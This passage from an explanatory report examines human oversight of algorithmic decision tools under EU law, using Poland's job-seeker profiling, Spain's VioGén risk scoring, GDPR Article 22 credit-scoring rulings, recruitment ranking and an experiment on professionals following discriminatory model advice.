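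Advisers and managers did not always use their discretion for the people who needed it most. Job centres with better results received extra money, which they could use for staff bonuses. The law allowed them to offer second-profile services to people in the first profile in exceptional cases, and offices used this exception to improve their figures, a practice one manager called "picking raisins". In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the bonuses undermined fitting intentions even where an adviser had the power to help.

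### How the Polish system ended

The system's critics included the Polish data protection authority and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group that went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women differently from men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to fall into the third profile.

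Poland's Human Rights Commissioner complained to the Constitutional Tribunal that the government had specified the data for profiling in a regulation, when parliament should have done so in a statute. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, which led the government to abolish the profiling system the following year. Parliament could have fixed this by listing the data in a statute and left the five-minute interviews in place, because the judgment did not depend on whether advisers could effectively oversee the software.

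### How VioGén scores danger

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess and monitor cases of violence against women by a current or former partner. By January 2025 it had produced more than 7.1 million risk assessments. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out the current procedure.

After a woman reports violence, or the police learn of it some other way, the officers investigating the case complete a standard form. It covers the violence, the suspect, the victim, any children and aggravating circumstances, and officers answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each indicator. The victim never fills it in herself. Officers should check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. They must finish a first assessment before she leaves the police station, but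 have up to 72 hours to improve it before the final version goes to the court.

The software converts the answers into one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it is a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to factors that studies have linked to repeat violence (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*). He declined to disclose the formula.

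Each level triggers compulsory protection measures, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button and tracking of the aggressor. It also sets how soon officers must reassess the case if nothing further happens.

| Level | Reassess within |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
| Low, with court measures in force | 60 days |
| Low, without them | 90 days |

### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

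Under the 2025 rules, officers may raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture. The instruction in general terms gives officers the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software, but its specific provisions mention only raising the level. An officer who thinks the software has overestimated the danger must apply the measures for the level it assigned and wait for a later assessment to lower it.

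Before these rules, officers had lowered the software's risk rating at least once. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the software rated a woman's risk as low and officers, without further enquiries, recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection she had received.

Officers who can raise a risk level but not lower it lack the full ability to override described in Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act. The limit is defensible because wrongly lowering a level can lead to a death, while wrongly keeping it high wastes police time. A provider could also defend it by citing the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4). But police time spent on an overestimated case is unavailable for an underestimated one, so some of the burden of the restriction falls on other victims.

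The one override that officers have creates more work. If an officer raises a case from medium to high, the police must reassess it about four times a month instead of once and provide stronger protection. An officer with many cases may therefore hesitate, even when certain of the danger. The instruction partly allows for this by requiring officers who cannot provide the required measures to inform whoever can assign more resources and record the problem in the system. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the police were monitoring 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3% more than the year before.

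Officers have seldom used the override. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that a 2014 study found officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, and that Spanish officials gave about the same figure ten years later. Both figures predate the current version of the system. As with the housing official, a low override rate does not by itself show whether officers have stopped checking.

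### What the deaths reveal about the score

The same investigation found that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. It examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings, in which the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Of all women assessed as negligible risk, 8% reported further harm, as did 14% of those assessed as low risk.

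The 55 deaths do not by themselves show that the software ranks cases badly. Suppose that 80,000 women are rated low, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, and 20,000 are rated higher, with three times that chance. Eight women in the low group and six in the higher group would be killed, so more than half of the deaths would be in the low group even though the software had correctly identified which group was in greater danger.

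The deaths do show the danger of taking a "low" rating to mean "safe", when it only means "at lower risk than others". The EDPS describes a similar problem with a separate partner-violence tool in the Basque Country, where police officers and judges reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed them uncritically.

### The audit and the new version

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) was a review by Eticas, which audits algorithms, and the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Eticas had offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit, but it never took place, so the reviewers worked without the code or the data. They relied on published research and the experiences of women, lawyers and support organisations, and could not measure the software's accuracy.

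Eticas took the 95% figure as a sign that officers were delegating their judgment to the system, and found it unclear who was responsible for the resulting level of protection. It also cited research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload grows. Most studies of VioGén were by people who had helped develop it or worked for the ministry or the police.

Eticas wanted the law to require independent audits. Since 2015, Spanish law had contained rules on auditing automated decisions by public authorities, but these covered only decisions made without human involvement. VioGén fell outside them because officers had the formal power to change its scores, however rarely they used it.

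The new version, VioGén-2, has run since October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2*, 2025). Its protocol took effect in mid-2025 and replaced several older instructions. The protocol abolished the "not appreciated" level, which was its clearest response to the criticism. The Interior Ministry acknowledged that some women with this rating were later assaulted, some seriously. Cases that would have received that rating now start at "low", so police have to reassess them at set intervals until they can justify closing them.

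The protocol also requires regular data protection training for staff with access to the system. When the software identifies a potentially lethal case, it adds a notice to the file recommending that the court order further assessment. This involves a second institution, which may have more time than the officer at the station. But the new rules do not limit how many cases one officer may handle.

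### Whether the AI Act would cover either tool

The Polish system would almost certainly fall outside the Act, as would a spreadsheet that adds up points for housing claims, because officials and job-centre staff discussed and agreed on the questions and most of the points, and the software applied their rules. A newer profiling tool that learned from job-seekers' records could count as an AI system, and would then probably be high-risk for the same reasons as the housing tool.

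VioGén is harder to classify under the Act. The Interior Ministry says that the system has no machine learning and that its cut-off points do not change in use. But the Act does not require an AI system to keep learning after deployment, so the origin of the formula matters more. If analysts derived the weights statistically from past cases, there is a reasonable argument that the software infers its outputs. If experts chose the weights after reading the research, the software is closer to a set of written rules. Eticas describes VioGén as a statistical system, while López Ossorio's account is compatible with either origin.

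If VioGén is an AI system, it is high-risk, because Annex III lists tools that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. As an older system used by a public authority, it would normally have until August 2030 to comply.

The origin of the weights makes no difference to the officer, since the form, the level and the pressure to accept it are the same. But it determines whether Article 26 requires the officer's employer to provide the necessary authority and support. That duty would have been useful in Poland, where it is difficult to see how a manager who prohibited overrides could have met it.

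### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and published a general criticism of them in 2022. He argued that such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can effectively oversee an algorithm's decisions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote his main claims and agree with them in *Humanwashing* (2026).

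According to Green, the evidence suggests that people struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and a rule requiring them to exercise judgment does not give them that ability. Green also argues that the requirement can do harm while appearing to add protection. An agency can answer concerns about a flawed tool by pointing to the person who has the final say, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The policy thereby helps to "legitimize" tools that the agency should not have adopted.

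Wilson and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and when the AI was already better than the person. When the person was better, the combination brought gains. This is a demanding comparison, because an official using AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than an unaided official. Many studies in such reviews are also experiments, without the colleagues, managers and consequences of a real office.

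The Polish case supports both steps of Green's argument. Advisers rarely corrected the software, and the ministry could still describe it as only advisory. The VioGén case supports the second step, because the officer's role kept the system outside Spain's audit rules.

Green's alternative moves the burden from the official to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this proposal, the Polish ministry would have had to explain why points were a good way to allocate help, and test whether advisers with 234 clients noticed wrong profiles. It piloted the questionnaire in 24 offices in 2013, but used the results to revise the wording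 and set the formula.

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment requires only a description of the oversight. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* takes a position close to Green's, arguing that oversight needs continuous, rigorous assessment and may otherwise make things worse for the people affected.

### The defence of discretion

Some scholars place more value on the official's judgment. Niklas argues that before authorities automate a decision, they should consider how much discretion it involves, alongside the rule of law and the effects on citizens. As the case of the homeless job-seeker shows, a list of 22 reasons cannot cover everyone's circumstances, so someone has to notice what the form leaves out and decide what it means for that person. Legislators often leave room for discretion for this purpose, and a rule that lets officials depart from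 the score protects it.

On this view, the rarity of overrides in Poland is a poor argument against giving officials the final say, because the advisers had five minutes, little training and managers who disapproved of overrides. The remedy would be to give advisers more time and better protection. Removing the power to override would have left the homeless person with the score alone.

Green's proposal is compatible with much of this. An agency that had to justify its tool might conclude that its advisers should decide without one, which would protect their discretion better than an override button. The main disagreement is over tools that are already in use or that an agency has good reason to keep. Even if oversight catches few errors, abolishing it could make matters worse. Spanish officers may raise the risk level too rarely, but preventing them from raising it would not help anyone.

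The raisin-picking is also a problem for defenders of discretion. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska do not regard the Polish advisers' freedom as a safeguard, because no legal criteria governed its use and unemployed people could not appeal. Such discretion can disadvantage the same people as a bad score would. Written criteria like those the Court of Justice demanded for passenger records would limit this problem, and a right to challenge decisions would expose some of the remaining cases.

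Green seems right that an agency should bear the burden of proof. His test is harder to apply to VioGén than to job centres, because the police cannot withhold protection from some women to find out whether the score was correct. But they could have a second officer assess a sample of cases blind, like the team leader in the housing office, then compare both assessments with what happened later.

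### More specific rules for platform workers

EU law is more precise about people who drive, deliver or do other jobs through an app. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers automated systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting them. It therefore includes decision-support tools whether or not they count as AI, so the question that makes VioGén's status uncertain does not arise.

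Article 10 requires the company to provide enough staff to oversee these systems effectively. They must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing it. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, involving the workers' representatives. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision.

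Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation and to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the company must send a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

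| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | High-risk AI systems | Any automated system that takes or supports significant decisions about platform workers |
| Staffing | "Necessary support" for overseers | Enough staff for effective oversight |
| Protection for people who override | None expressly | No dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment |
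| Review for the person affected | None in these articles | Written reply within two weeks |

Several of these rules address what went wrong in Poland. Protection from punishment would have weakened the managers' pressure on advisers, and a right to review would have given the unemployed a way to challenge a profile. The directive covers neither group because it applies only to digital labour platforms.

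An inspector can also use the staffing rule to estimate how many reviewers a company needs. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends 300 suspensions a day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The checks would require 6,000 minutes of work a day, or about 13 people working 450 minutes each. If the company employs two, they have three minutes per case, and the company will struggle to claim that its staffing is sufficient. However, the directive does not specify a minimum time, so an employee who clicks "suspend" after a few seconds may still count as the human who took the decision. A two-week wait can also leave the worker without income for that time.

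Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a courier's rights under it now depend on what their country has done. Directives bind governments, so a worker in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce these articles directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions still apply.

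### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires human oversight at a later stage, when users complain about a decision. Platforms may use software to remove posts or suspend accounts, but Article 20 requires them to let users complain free of charge for at least six months afterwards. Small companies are mostly exempt. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

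"Under the supervision" is weaker than the Platform Work Directive's requirement that a human being take the decision. One employee could perhaps supervise software that handles thousands of complaints and read only a few of them. The rule also helps only people who complain, and someone who doesn't understand why a post disappeared may never complain. The rule does concentrate staff time on disputed cases. If a platform removes 100,000 posts and 2% of the users complain, its staff examine 2,000 cases instead of 100,000.

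The law makes it fairly easy to see whether such reviews change anything. Platforms have to publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how often they reversed the original decision. The largest must also report how many people work on content moderation in each EU language, and what qualifications and support they have. The median time does not show how long anyone spent working on a complaint, but a reversal rate close to zero would at least be a reason to question the reviews.

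Publishing figures does not ensure that anyone acts on them. By 2015 the Polish ministry knew how short the interviews were and how rarely advisers changed a profile, but it kept the system for another four years.

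## Credit scores and hiring recommendations

Spain's audit rules did not cover VioGén because officers could change its scores, though they rarely did. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar limit. It restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank or an employer can avoid it by having a member of staff make the decision. Lenders who consult credit scores and recruiters who use software rankings therefore need to know how much that person must contribute. Both usually work under caseload pressure, and their tools are generally high-risk under the AI Act.

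### What Article 22 restricts

In principle, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are based solely on automated processing, such as profiling. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

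Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers any software that processes personal data, whether or not it counts as AI. The housing office's points spreadsheet probably falls outside the AI Act, but Article 22 would apply if the office used the totals to refuse claims automatically.

In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, data protection authorities explained how much a person must do. If staff routinely apply the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved, and at what stage.

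The guidelines expect somebody to consider all the relevant data, which is closer to a rule about time than anything in Article 14. Suppose a loan officer has to decide 90 applications in a 450-minute day and needs 12 minutes to read a file properly. The officer can properly read at most 37 files, so the bank would struggle to show that anyone considered all the relevant data for most applicants. The guidelines are not binding and set no minimum time, but a regulator could do this calculation without observing any decisions.

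### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies businesses with information on consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate, for example, how likely that person is to repay a loan.

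After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

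The Wiesbaden court worried about a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

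The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Court found the effects significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. A narrower reading would let organisations circumvent Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another take the decision.

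Credit scoring is still permitted, but "only under certain conditions", according to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law provided one. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

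The ruling makes a loan officer's signature less useful as a defence. The CJEU considered how banks generally respond to low scores, not whether anybody at the lender had read OQ's file, so SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its customers behave. An agency that wanted to stay outside Article 22 would need customers who often lend to people with low scores or refuse people with high ones.

The Court did not say how much reliance is "strong", and a refusal rate alone cannot show whether reliance is strong. Officers who studied every file might still refuse nearly everyone with a very low score, because most of those people are poor risks. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the recommended cut-off. Suppose a bank approves 72% of applicants who score 50 to 52, but only 6% of those who score 47 to 49. The two groups carry almost the same risk, so the officers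 are evidently relying on the score to decide. If the bank approved 66% of the lower group, its officers would probably be weighing other evidence as well.

The ruling less clearly covers a bank that calculates its own scores. The CJEU was concerned about the gap that arises when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it, whereas a bank with its own model should be able to explain the result itself. The broad definition of "decision" could still apply, but the judgment does not settle this.

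### Shortlists and the applicants nobody reads

Recruitment software usually scores applicants for the same organisation that makes the hiring decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and describe the usual steps in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The software extracts details from each CV and the job description, and turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the applicants by how closely their lists match the job's. Recruiters review a shortlist and make the final decision.

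Cosine similarity, a common measure of the match, depends on how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Real lists are long, but the calculation is the same with two numbers. If the job description becomes (3, 4) and a CV becomes (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. A recruiter who sees 0.96 cannot tell what it means about the applicant, because the numbers in the lists do not stand for anything as definite as years of experience. Older programs that count shared keywords are easier to check, but they are worse at recognising when different phrases mean the same thing.

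Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and a recruiter needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 22 working days, while reading only the 40 that the software ranks highest would take less than a day. If the recruiter reads only those 40, nobody has considered the other 960 applicants. Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies to those 960, even though a person chose whom to hire.

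The employer might be able to rely on the contract exception. The data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones before drawing up a shortlist. A heavy caseload can therefore help justify automation under Article 22. The employer would still have to tell applicants about the automated decision and let the rejected ones ask for a person to intervene. If 5% of the 960 did so, the recruiter would have 48 more applications to read, about one more day's work.

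### The explanation a person can demand

The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions under Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated them insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency had not explained the assessment properly, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

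The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every calculation step is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill, or after two more years at the same address.

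The Court also limited the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used against OQ. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not rule out access to trade secrets altogether.

Such an explanation would also help the loan officer. Under Article 14(4)(c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, and a bank that buys a bare score generally does not know how the agency arrived at it. The officer needs the explanation before deciding, but the GDPR gives the applicant the right to request it, and applicants will usually do so only after a refusal.

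Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment systems that use another company's language model to read and score CVs. The recruitment company may lack technical information that only the model's developer has, and so be unable to give a good explanation. An employer may then struggle to oversee the system, and applicants bear the consequences. The researchers propose a list of questions that providers can use to collect the evidence the AI Act requires, but the list does not oblige the developer to answer.

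If a person genuinely takes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Someone who wants to know what role the software played would then have to rely on other rights, such as Article 86 of the AI Act once the high-risk rules apply. An explanation under Article 86 covers the system's role in the deployer's decision, whereas the CJEU requires an explanation of how the score was produced.

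### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to loosen these rules. It proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal, which is separate from the AI Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and other laws. It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank that refused loans automatically would no longer have to argue that its staff could not do the work.

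The change has met resistance. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found in March that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop it. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft published in June by two European Parliament committees also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions.

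The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the position's main changes to the GDPR, such as those on pseudonymised data and scientific research. None concerns Article 22, so the Council has probably kept the article as it is. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the two institutions adopt a final text, the 2018 rules and the CJEU's reading of them apply.

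### One loan application under both laws

Article 22 and Article 14 both concern people and software, but they ask different questions.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did a person really take this decision? | Can a person effectively oversee this system? |
| Software covered | Any that processes personal data | High-risk AI systems |
| Who must comply | The organisation that takes the automated decision | The provider; Article 26 adds duties for the deployer |
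| If a person genuinely decides | The article does not apply | The system is still high-risk |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 for new credit and hiring tools |

Suppose a self-employed translator applies to a bank for an €8,000 loan in 2028. The bank developed the AI model it uses, so it is both provider and deployer. The model scores the translator 46 out of 100, and the bank recommends refusal for scores below 50.

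In one version of events, a loan officer spends 25 minutes on the application, reads three years of tax returns and calls the applicant, a translator, about a bad year. The officer refuses the loan because a large client has just left. A person made this decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply. But the screen showed only the number 46, with no reasons. The bank's developers know that the model underrates people with irregular incomes but have never told the loan officers, and nobody monitors the scores for patterns. The bank fails Article 14 of the AI Act because the officer can neither understand the model's limits nor interpret its output. Reading the file carefully doesn't fix this, since the low score may have made the bad year look worse than it was.

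In the other version, the software refuses the loan within a second. Two trained analysts monitor refusal rates for different groups of applicants. They can see the reasons for each score, reverse any refusal and switch the model off. The bank may well satisfy Article 14, which does not require a person to make each decision. But nobody considered the translator's application, so Article 22 applies. The refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies, and even then the bank must normally have a person intervene if the translator asks.

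Baum and Laux describe this difference in terms of causes. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, without whom there would be no decision, while Article 14 calls for somebody who can correct the system from outside. On Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine it is, but under the data protection authorities' guidelines, the decision is still solely automated if the sign-off is routine and has no real influence.

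To comply with both laws, a bank could combine the two versions by having officers read the files and analysts monitor the model. The officers would need enough time to read and access to the analysts' findings. If officers had five minutes per file and mostly accepted the score, the bank could violate Article 22 even with a person on every case, and the analysts would be its only effective oversight.

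### Presuming that a tool is automatic

In this last situation, the bank could follow the EDPS's advice to treat a tool that staff rely on heavily as if it were automatic. The EDPS calls this a "presumption of automation by default".

Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers decided whether to send a suspect to custody or a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool's rating. Observers worried that officers might come to rely on the tool so much that it would in effect make the decision.

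Under the presumption, the bank would not count the loan officer as a safeguard. It would appoint someone else to monitor the scores, and it could give every refused applicant the same right to a review that Article 22 grants after automated decisions. The EDPS also wants screens that encourage critical thinking, and showing only the number 46 does not do that.

The EDPS's advice has no legal force and, like the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, sets no threshold for heavy reliance. It is more useful than the ruling to a cautious bank in one respect, because the bank can adopt the presumption on the day it introduces a tool, while the reliance the CJEU described becomes visible only after staff have handled many applications.

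The presumption does not guarantee that the added oversight works. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by promoting fairness. An experiment by the Commission's researchers suggests that oversight by experienced professionals may be neither meaningful nor effective.

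### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people prevent discrimination when software advises them. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that represented performance at work. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and the loan grew to 300 units. Applicants could repay the lender any amount, including nothing. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 units.

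The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 85%. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

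The advice came with an explanation showing a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics, so professionals with the generic model could see that a woman lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also told professionals with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair model that relying on it would prevent discrimination on protected characteristics.

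### How the advice changed the choices

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but those with advice earned no more than those without.

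| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That describes their individual choices well, but the generic model still reversed the gender bias. Weak influence can do this if it is mostly in one direction. Suppose professionals working alone would choose the woman in 54 of 100 man-woman pairs. A model recommends the man in 80 of those pairs, and the professionals overrule it in four out of five disagreements. The number of women chosen still falls to about 47.

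The professionals had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences also influenced their choices. About 60% preferred Germans, although Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians. The influence was about equally strong whether they had advice from the fair model, advice from the generic one or no advice. The experiment found no sign that fair advice helped prejudiced people to discriminate more precisely, as some research had suggested it might. But people still overrode fair advice in favour of applicants they already preferred.

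This is awkward for Article 14(4)(d), which requires that overseers be able to override the output. The article protects an applicant from a biased model only if the person overriding it is less biased, or at least biased in a different way. Sterz and colleagues' condition that overseers have fitting intentions covers this problem in theory, but in practice an employer would have to check overrides for patterns of bias, just as it checks the model. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend such reviews and regular monitoring of final outcomes.

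The results are also relevant to Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about awareness as a remedy. The professionals with the generic model knew that it could lead them to discriminate and could see on the screen how it did so, yet they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Because the researchers warned everyone who used the generic model, the experiment cannot show whether the warning reduced their reliance. But the warning and the visible explanation together were not enough to prevent a biased result.

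### What the professionals said

Thirteen volunteers from the experiment also took part in one-hour interviews and small workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. An employer that rewards quick hiring may therefore get little benefit from an overseer who privately thinks a ranking is unfair.

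Participants were most willing to let software analyse data, less willing to let it guide their decisions, and least willing to trust it with impressions such as how an interview went. They believed they were better than software at weighing an individual's circumstances. They also complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. A lender could provide some of this feedback by telling officers which of their loans had been repaid, but it would not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

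*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that addresses both human and machine bias, including through training, company rules on fairness, and data that show staff their own biases. These measures go beyond what Article 14 expressly requires, but a deployer could adopt them all under Article 26, which lets organisations arrange their own resources.

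### What the experiment cannot show

The choices were simpler than real ones. These professionals had to pick one of two people from six facts, whereas a recruiter can reject both applicants or ask for another interview. They stood to gain or lose a few euros, and no manager would question their choices. Some workshop volunteers criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice. Real employers are also unlikely to buy openly discriminatory software, so their staff may have less reason to be suspicious than the people in the experiment.

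The fair models may not have been entirely fair either. Leaving out gender does not remove its influence if other data, such as income, differ between men and women. The researchers tried a more sophisticated method of correcting for gender and nationality together, but could not get satisfactory results. They also measured the models' accuracy on repeated splits of the data used to develop them, so the models might do worse with new applicants.

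The experiment also does not show how professionals decide under time pressure. Gaudeul and colleagues report no time limit on the choices, and 12 pairs are a short task compared with a recruiter's 1,000 applications. The aversion they found might weaken in a busy office, where accepting the ranking saves work. The pathologists in the countdown experiment relied on advice slightly more when they had only ten seconds. But the aversion might also grow if hurried recruiters fell back on their own habits. A version with 120 pairs and a fixed working time would be closer to a real caseload, and would show whether the professionals' choices moved towards the model's over the day.

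## The draft European standard on human oversight, and how to test it

The experiment with hiring and lending professionals measured what people did with a model's advice. Article 14 does not require providers to make such measurements, and it does not explain how to show that oversight is effective. A European standard now in preparation could settle both points, and its draft includes a clause on testing for automation bias.

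### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must show compliance another way.

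CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, write these standards at the Commission's request through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including human oversight. It calls for testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The part on human oversight is two sentences long and requires the specifications to cover every element of Article 14. Elsewhere, the request refers to this part for sector-specific requirements, but that part contains none.

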